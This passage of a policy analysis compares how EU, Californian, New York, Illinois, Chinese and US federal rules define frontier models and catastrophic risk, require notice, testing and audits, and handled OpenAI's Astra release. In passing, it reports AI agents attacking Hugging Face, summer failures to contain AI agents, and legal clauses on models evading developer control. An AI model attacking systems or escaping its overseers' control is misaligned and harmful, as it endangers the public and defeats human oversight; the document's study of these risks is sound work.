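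Both rates are roughly in line with published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the sixfold rate is slightly above the range. The paper measured how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology may not fall at exactly the same pace.

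A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one, so a regulator who looks only at the number of training operations can misjudge which is more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

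CSIS used Epoch's estimates to count the models above each compute threshold. As of May 2026, three were above 10^26: GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's presumption covered about six times as many of the listed models as California's definition. But companies often keep their compute figures secret, so a model may be missing from the top group only because Epoch had too little information to estimate its compute.

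### How the EU can reach below its line

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of experts that advises it.

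Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, how autonomously it can work and which tools it can use. A model could qualify because of its abilities even if it is small and efficient, or because it reaches many people even if it is less capable.

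A designated company takes on the extra duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the Commission must first find out about the model. A surprisingly capable model below 10^25 could therefore be on sale for some time before the duties apply. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

A company above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It may cite weak benchmark results, for example, but not its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk rather than proof that none exists.

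The standard covers "the most advanced" models, so it rises whenever one company moves ahead. The European Commission confirms that it has no fixed level of ability in mind. A relative standard keeps the category small, but after a capability jump at one company, a rival could argue that its own model is no longer among the most advanced, even though that model is just as dangerous as before.

The Commission must also update the compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, when technology makes this necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Benchmarks would measure ability more directly than compute does, but they also go out of date, as ExploitBench did when Astra got the maximum score.

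California officials cannot bring other developers under SB 53 by designation. CSIS found that an earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required another statute. Legislators later dropped the reporting requirement.

### Large companies, small companies and start-ups

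SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from falling below the threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

Some of the act's duties apply to everyone who trains a frontier model, although CSIS describes it as covering only the large developers. A small frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. Large developers must also write a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The Attorney General can use the act's civil penalty against large developers but not against small ones that ignore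 their duties.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would have little or no revenue, so it would be exempt from the heavier duties even if its first model were far ahead of everyone else's. If it then earned $1 billion in revenue in 2027, the duties would begin only in 2028. The final version of New York's act has the same revenue test, according to CSIS.

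Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, would set thresholds for spending instead. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months, which could include rich start-ups without revenue. EU law covers any provider that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

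Some people think the existing thresholds are too low. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

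Rough arithmetic supports his point about cost. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 5.6 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 operations cost about $11 million. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add a lot, but many start-ups can raise such sums. At the same price, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, close to the $100 million cost test in California's failed SB 1047. As chips become cheaper, more small firms will be able to cross either compute threshold.

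Sacks's complaint is hard to address without making the efficiency problem worse. Cheaper computing pushes more harmless start-ups above a fixed threshold, while better training methods leave a growing number of dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more start-ups, but also more dangerous models. A revenue test exempts start-ups without moving the threshold, but it also exempts the well-funded newcomer. The EU's combination seems better suited to a capability jump, since a company above the threshold can try to show that its model is harmless and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. However, it leaves companies near the threshold less certain of their legal duties.

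### Thresholds that companies set themselves

The alternative to compute is to look at what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must, or has promised to, apply stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It allows several tiers but does not specify where to set them.

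The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

Anthropic similarly divides chemical and biological dangers into two levels. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help in making novel ones that could do far more damage. Both companies define the higher level by a new kind of danger, not just a better score on the same test.

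Capability thresholds avoid the main faults of compute thresholds. They apply to efficient small models as well as wasteful large ones, and a developer can test a model again after adding tools or changing the software around it. But a company cannot use them to determine before training whether it will have duties, and they depend on tests that may miss a capability.

A more serious weakness is that the regulated company sets the threshold. It also usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, even though a finding of danger could delay a profitable product. Because the threshold depends on words such as "significant", two honest companies could disagree about the same evidence.

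A company may also set its threshold for much larger disasters than those the statute describes. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching a threshold that OpenAI set for thousands of victims. SB 53 does not require any state body to approve the thresholds beforehand.

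### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

Most of SB 53's main duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly every phrase in it excludes something.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material". No one needs to have been hurt yet, but a remote or purely speculative danger is not enough. Nothing suggests that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did harm on the scale set out in the statute, but it makes a larger attack easier to foresee.

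The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition therefore includes dangers from unreleased models, such as theft of a stored model. It excludes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. The act's separate chapter on whistleblowers is wider because it applies nearly the same definition to foundation models, meaning broadly trained general-purpose models of any size.

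The model must "materially contribute" to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It does not have to be the only cause. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

All this harm must arise from "a single incident", which the act does not define. If a model steals $1.2 billion from one bank, the loss clearly meets the test. If copies of the model steal $10 million from each of 120 banks over several months, a developer could argue that there were 120 incidents, none of them large enough.

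During the incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack probably falls outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients die, because a human is supervising the model. Yet one obvious worry about Anthropic's Mythos was that it would help human hackers. The weapons clause has no oversight condition, so it covers a model that only advises a human attacker.

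The act then excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm done together with other software when the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The third exclusion is likely to cause the most argument. It plainly covers a model that repeats a textbook, but a model that collects fragments from hundreds of papers, corrects the mistakes and explains the result to a beginner has arguably produced something that was not available in a similar form. A court may have to decide how much a model must rework public information before the exclusion stops applying.

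### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

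| | Catastrophic risk (California) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models, or have an equivalent impact |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market |
| Number of events | One incident | No limit |
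| What the model does | Helps with certain weapons, acts criminally without supervision, or evades control | No fixed list |
| Harm to rights or society | Not included | Included |

The European Union's *Recital 110* lists risks such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The European Commission adds loss of control over a model. A human-directed attack on a hospital network or a long series of medium-sized thefts would fit the EU's definition much more easily than California's. California's definition also leaves out gradual and social harms, such as damage to elections.

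California's numerical thresholds let a company see fairly quickly whether a possible accident counts, whereas "significant impact" leaves a lot to the Commission's judgment. The thresholds are less helpful for a model with unfamiliar abilities, because a developer that can't say what the model will do can hardly say whether an accident would injure 40 people or 60. New York and Illinois have adopted the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, CSIS reports.

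### The yearly review of California's definitions

The Department of Technology must report on SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send its recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still describe models and developers at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes companies with ample resources.

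The department must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply to it.

These criteria conflict. Compute is simple and known early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Capability tests track the danger more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold combined with a power to designate particular models, as in the EU, although the designated companies would lose some of the early certainty that the act favours.

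If Congress adopted its own definition, the department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed. A federal definition could therefore affect California's even if Congress did not preempt the state laws.

The department can only recommend changes, so the figure of 10^26 will remain until the legislature amends the law. In the EU, the Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole statute. California's mandatory review covers only the three definitions of models and developers, so the department has no duty to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident rule and the condition about human oversight.

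## Telling governments before a more capable model is released

When a new model is far more capable than its predecessors, the developer normally finds out first. Several laws require developers to give notice of a new model, but most tie that notice to the size of the training run or to the release date. Laws rarely require notice within a set time after a company discovers that its model has become dangerous.

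### Europe: notice before training ends

The EU requires the earliest notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the standard for high-impact capabilities or the company learns that it will.

The second alternative can bring the deadline forward by months, because developers reserve computing power long before they use it. The Act's preamble makes this point (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page). Suppose a company finalizes plans in January for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations that will last until the end of June. At a steady pace, the run will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 around the end of March, but the company already knows this in January, so it must send its notice that month.

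The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the standard. The Commission then adds the model to a public list unless it accepts that the model is an exception. It can also designate a model that a company failed to report. Article 52 has no waiting period, so the company can keep training.

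An early notice can't include much about a model's dangers because nobody knows what the model will be able to do months later. Article 52 does not require a second notice if later tests produce unexpected results.

Article 52 has one trigger based on capability, because compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A company whose model stays below that threshold but matches the best models available should therefore arguably notify the Commission too. It would have to judge this itself, without a fixed test, and a company that preferred to wait could easily find reasons to.

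Companies that signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice have also promised to give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the EU market. In the report, the company describes the model, how it assessed and reduced the systemic risks, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can use the report to check whether the company is complying with the Act. The report should show a jump in ability, but the AI Office might not receive it until the day of release.

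IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion fits awkwardly with a notice due during training, and a company with no plans to sell a model could argue that it owes no notice.

### The American states: publication and registration

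California requires a company to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The company does not have to send the report to any state agency in advance.

California requires every frontier developer to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and to give people a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.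 The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a proper report, but nobody can use the report to delay the release.

Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This removes a possible reason to avoid outside testing, but it also lets testers have a model for months before the public hears anything. It is unclear whether improving the software around an unchanged model produces a "substantially modified version", even if the model becomes much more capable as a result.

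New York's act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The duty depends on the company's status, so a registered company does not have to register again just because its next model is more capable. The office learns from registration which companies to supervise and how to reach them.

Illinois goes a little further. From the start of 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to KPMG. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and companies that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Because the rule covers development, Illinois will know which companies are building frontier models before they release them, though not necessarily when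 a model's capabilities jump.

### China: assessment before public launch

China's rules apply to generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing rules allow ten working days after a service starts, but in practice the regulator expects generative AI companies to finish the process before launch.

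The assessment mostly covers the training data and whether the model produces forbidden content. The regulator can delay a launch by not completing the filing, so it has more power over timing than an Article 52 notice gives the AI Office. But these rules do not cover a model used only by its developer's staff, and a sudden gain in hacking ability does not by itself require a new filing.

### Washington: from compulsory reports to voluntary access

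The US federal government briefly imposed a reporting duty on AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

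In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. CSIS traces the high thresholds in the state bills back to the order's compute threshold. Because the reports included test results, the government would probably have learned of a dangerous jump in capabilities eventually, but perhaps only from the next scheduled report.

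The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of 2 June, uses a capability trigger but makes participation voluntary. Officials develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". A developer can request that decision during development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that offers a week is still within the scheme. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance.

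The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model would not qualify by becoming much better at designing pathogens. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration completed the detailed framework in early August but did not plan to publish it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had seen it.

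The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models before their public release under separate agreements with five developers. It studies the models' capabilities and what they mean for national security. This testing is more informative than a written notice. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

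Observers dispute how voluntary the federal scheme is in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now in effect need permission. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Kristian Stout, who supports the order's voluntary design, has a similar concern. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warns that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. OpenAI's statement is good evidence of government influence, but it doesn't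 show what would have happened if the company had refused.

### Astra, date by date

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows what these rules required in practice. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

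| Date in 2026 | What happened | Notice required by law | What OpenAI did voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical | None because of this finding | Published the finding and promised tests with government agencies |
| 1 September | OpenAI named Astra Critical | None because of this finding | Published some of its evidence and described its safeguards |
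| 3 September | OpenAI began the rollout | California's transparency report | Promised a model report for the EU if the release included customers there |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, says that the company concluded the night before, after several days of tests, that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and said it would work with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name. It publicly repeated its assessment of Astra on 18 August.

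OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, added that Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws during one evaluation, and that OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. The company would not give a date for the general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days after the announcement. The August warning gave people 27 days to prepare, compared with two for anyone who waited for the formal designation.

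If Astra's training exceeded 10^25 operations and OpenAI planned to sell it in Europe, the company probably had to notify the Commission long before August. The test results did not create a new deadline. In California, the transparency report was due at release on 3 September, and OpenAI had said it would publish a system card at launch. OpenAI's summaries of risks from internal use followed a separate schedule. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and China's rules would have applied only if OpenAI had offered Astra to the public there.

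California law restricted what OpenAI could say in August. If the company had assured customers that Astra posed no unusual danger, the Attorney General might have sued it for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it could lawfully have said nothing. The result would be similar if the same events happened in January 2027, because registration in New York and a disclosure statement in Illinois would identify OpenAI as a frontier developer but would not require it to report the finding.

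### Should crossing a threshold be reportable?

None of these laws clearly requires a company to report promptly that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous ability. Europe comes closest, but its standard depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, not on whether it has gained a particular dangerous skill. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public, but the incident-reporting duty they enacted does not cover a worrying test result.

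The best argument for a reporting duty is that it gives defenders time. If a model can break into well-protected software, then hospitals, banks and software makers need to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, and the clearinghouse could do more with several weeks' warning. The warning would be useful even if the developer did not release its model, since rivals may soon build something comparable.

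This warning is currently voluntary. OpenAI gave one, but a company that feared losing customers or attracting regulators might not. After this summer's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally. That proposal concerns accidents and internal use, but the reasoning applies at least as well to dangerous test results, because the government can still act before anybody is hurt.

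One objection is that reports can leak. A list of the companies with the best hacking models would help thieves choose a target, and a report describing the flaws a model had found would be worse. A first notice could omit the flaws and give only the model's name, the kind of danger and a contact. California already keeps companies' summaries of internal risks out of public records and limits which officials may read them, and a reporting duty could use the same protections.

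Vague triggers are a bigger problem. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. A duty to report that began at the first stage would produce false alarms, while one that began at the second would have given governments two days' warning before release. Companies also define their own thresholds, so they could avoid reporting by setting them high. A government threshold would solve that problem, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the June order's benchmarks could support a compulsory system. But a legislature could hardly fine a company for failing to report a model that crossed a secret threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press) suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that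 developers know when a review applies to them.

The most serious objection is that a duty to report bad results gives companies a reason not to test, since a developer that never tests a model for hacking ability has no result to report. The treatment of Anthropic may add to this incentive, because a company that saw the government restrict a rival's models could decide that candour is dangerous. Lawmakers would need to combine a reporting duty with compulsory tests at fixed points, and make clear that a report does not by itself stop a release.

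A two-stage duty would deal with much of this. The company would send a short confidential notice within a few days of finding that it could not rule out the highest danger level, and then a fuller report once it had reached a conclusion. OpenAI took the first step publicly within a day, so the burden looks small compared with the value of several weeks' warning.

Requiring companies to notify the US government before a release would probably take an act of Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the Trump administration could not lawfully have made its June scheme compulsory without statutory authority. Biden's order had relied on such authority, but Trump's cites no statute that would support a mandate. Among the pending bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, audits and security testing for frontier systems, while the AI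 Incident Reporting Act covers what happens after a serious incident. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House does not provide for advance notice either; the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors, board committees and internal controls.

### Warning other countries

A model that can attack widely used software endangers people outside its developer's country, yet no general rule requires an American company to warn their governments. The EU's notice requirement applies to foreign companies only if they want to sell in Europe. A company that kept its model off the European market could avoid the requirement even if hackers could use the model against European hospitals.

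International law places most duties of this kind on states. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which a state must notify other states if a release of radioactive material might affect them. A similar treaty for AI would bind companies only if governments passed the duty on to them. It would need to cover test results as well as accidents to give anyone time to prepare.

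American policy may even make it harder to notify foreign governments before a release. It is unclear whether they can be "trusted partners" under the June framework, and Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. CSIS reports that the June export controls blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. But restricting access to a model need not prevent a company from warning people that it exists, and OpenAI's August announcement reached foreign governments at the same time as everyone else.

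The ethical case for warning foreign governments before release is strong, because people abroad face the risk but have no say over the developer or the government that oversees it. A company can also help them by reporting the flaws its model finds to whoever maintains the software, as OpenAI said it was doing with Astra's two discoveries. A repair to a widely used program protects users in every country if they install it before someone else finds the same flaw.

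## Safety testing and outside audits

A company must look for dangerous abilities in its model before it can warn people about them. Lawmakers can require the company to test the model, to publish how it tests, or to let an outsider check its work. A company can meet any one of these duties without meeting the others, though people often confuse them. For example, it might test a model thoroughly and tell nobody, or publish a testing policy that its staff ignore.

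### Which laws require what

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the provider must document it. Article 55 does not require the provider to publish the results, and CSIS points out that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations.

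The voluntary Code of Practice goes further by committing companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A company could hardly use the first exception after a capability jump, because the new model would not be similar to the old one. The second is more worrying, since few organisations can test the most advanced models. A company that relies on it must at least allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

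California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses third parties, but the act sets no minimum number of tests and no standard for them. A company could lawfully write that it uses no outside evaluators. Because the company must follow its own framework, a detailed one creates more duties than a vague one. New York's final act also leaves outside evaluation optional. CSIS reports that the original bill required it but that the requirement met fierce opposition.

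From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Dunne (2026) observes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction imposes this duty. But like California, Illinois lets the company choose its safety tests.

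### How audits entered and left SB 53

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for less than two months in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes how Senator Wiener agreed to add it. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (the draft's name for a safety framework) and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check.

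The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also answered the main practical objection, that hardly any qualified auditors existed. Commenters on the draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had complained of an immature market, a lack of evaluation standards and poor access to models. The committee thought that requiring audits by law would help create the market, and that a start date in 2030 would give auditors about four years to prepare.

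Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

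The legislature also cut several smaller provisions that would have made outside checks more useful. The July version of the bill would have required companies to disclose how long outside evaluators had a model before release, how much access they had, whether they were independent, and whether the company had restricted what they could tell the public or the government. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company can therefore report that an outside firm took part without disclosing that the firm had only three days to test the model and was bound by a confidentiality agreement.

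The July bill would also have required companies to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. It would have restricted contracts that stop firms working on catastrophic risk from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General, but legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July amendments would have counted a model's first crossing of a company's own danger threshold as a reportable incident. The final law also omits this provision, which would have filled much of the gap in California's notice rules.

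### What an audit checks and what an evaluation checks

In an audit of the kind Illinois requires, the auditor reads records and interviews staff to check whether the company has followed the rules, including its own. A model evaluator instead gives the model tasks to find out what it can do or how it tends to behave.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the audit as a check of compliance with one section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material departures from these requirements, recommend improvements to the company's procedures for complying, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so the audit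 covers it only as far as the company's framework does.

Suppose a company's framework promises four hacking tests before each release, followed by approval from a senior officer. If the company runs the tests, files the results and gets the approval, it should pass the audit on this point, even if the tests were designed for a weaker model and miss the new model's most dangerous ability. The auditor does not have to decide whether four tests were enough or whether the company set its danger threshold too high.

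Conversely, a company might skip its approval process and leave a model poorly protected against theft, yet an outside evaluator could find that the model gives no useful help with weapons. The evaluation would be reassuring about that one danger but would not reveal the company's failures.

A compliance audit is still worth having because it can reveal that staff skipped a promised test or changed a threshold under commercial pressure, which testing the model would not show. It also gives executives a reason to keep proper records. But the Illinois act lacks the second part of California's abandoned audit, a search for promises too vague to check, so a company that promises only "appropriate" tests will pass more easily than one that lists specific tests.

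A yearly audit is also too slow to catch a capability jump. Suppose an auditor delivers a report in March 2028, a new model turns out to be far more capable in April, and the company releases it in May. The next report might not arrive until March 2029, and the company would then have another 30 days to publish it. Astra's rollout began 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

The first audits may also be thin. In Illinois, the duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. That is about 18 months after the governor signed the law, much less than the four years California's committee thought the market needed. But the companies already have frameworks under California's law, so the auditors will not have to wait for new ones.

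### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

An outside check is less convincing if the company can choose a friendly auditor, threaten to withhold payment or hide a bad report. To address some of these problems, Illinois prohibits the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

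The company still selects and pays its auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The audit provisions do not require a company to change auditors after a certain number of years.

Under the Illinois act, auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give them the right to run their own tests on a model. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the act permits, so they may be unable to check whether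 a deleted passage contained a trade secret.

California returned to outside checks in 2026 with two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for approval and develop procedures for suspending or ending it, for example after a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, calls it a voluntary framework.

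Under SB 813, an approved organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result. The organisation does not have to publish its findings about a client or send them to the state. Its yearly report to the agency and the legislature covers its own methods, governance and funding. The benefit to a developer is mainly legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that met the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Such an audit could therefore help the company's defence, but it would not give the company immunity.

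Lawmakers also narrowed the kind of audit that SB 813 covers. An earlier draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The enacted definition covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although applicants for approval must still show expertise in assessing risk. The audit is therefore closer to Illinois's compliance audit than to a test of what a model can do.

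Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps people find qualified auditors and makes it harder for unqualified ones to pose as experts. The law or contract that calls for an audit still determines who pays for it and who reads it, because the registry does not itself produce an assessment of any model.

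On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

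Under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. This is more demanding than checking whether the company followed its own procedures, because a control can be in place and still fail. But the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditor reports to the board committee rather than the public. The committee has the power to act on the findings and must make sure that the company fixes any problems.

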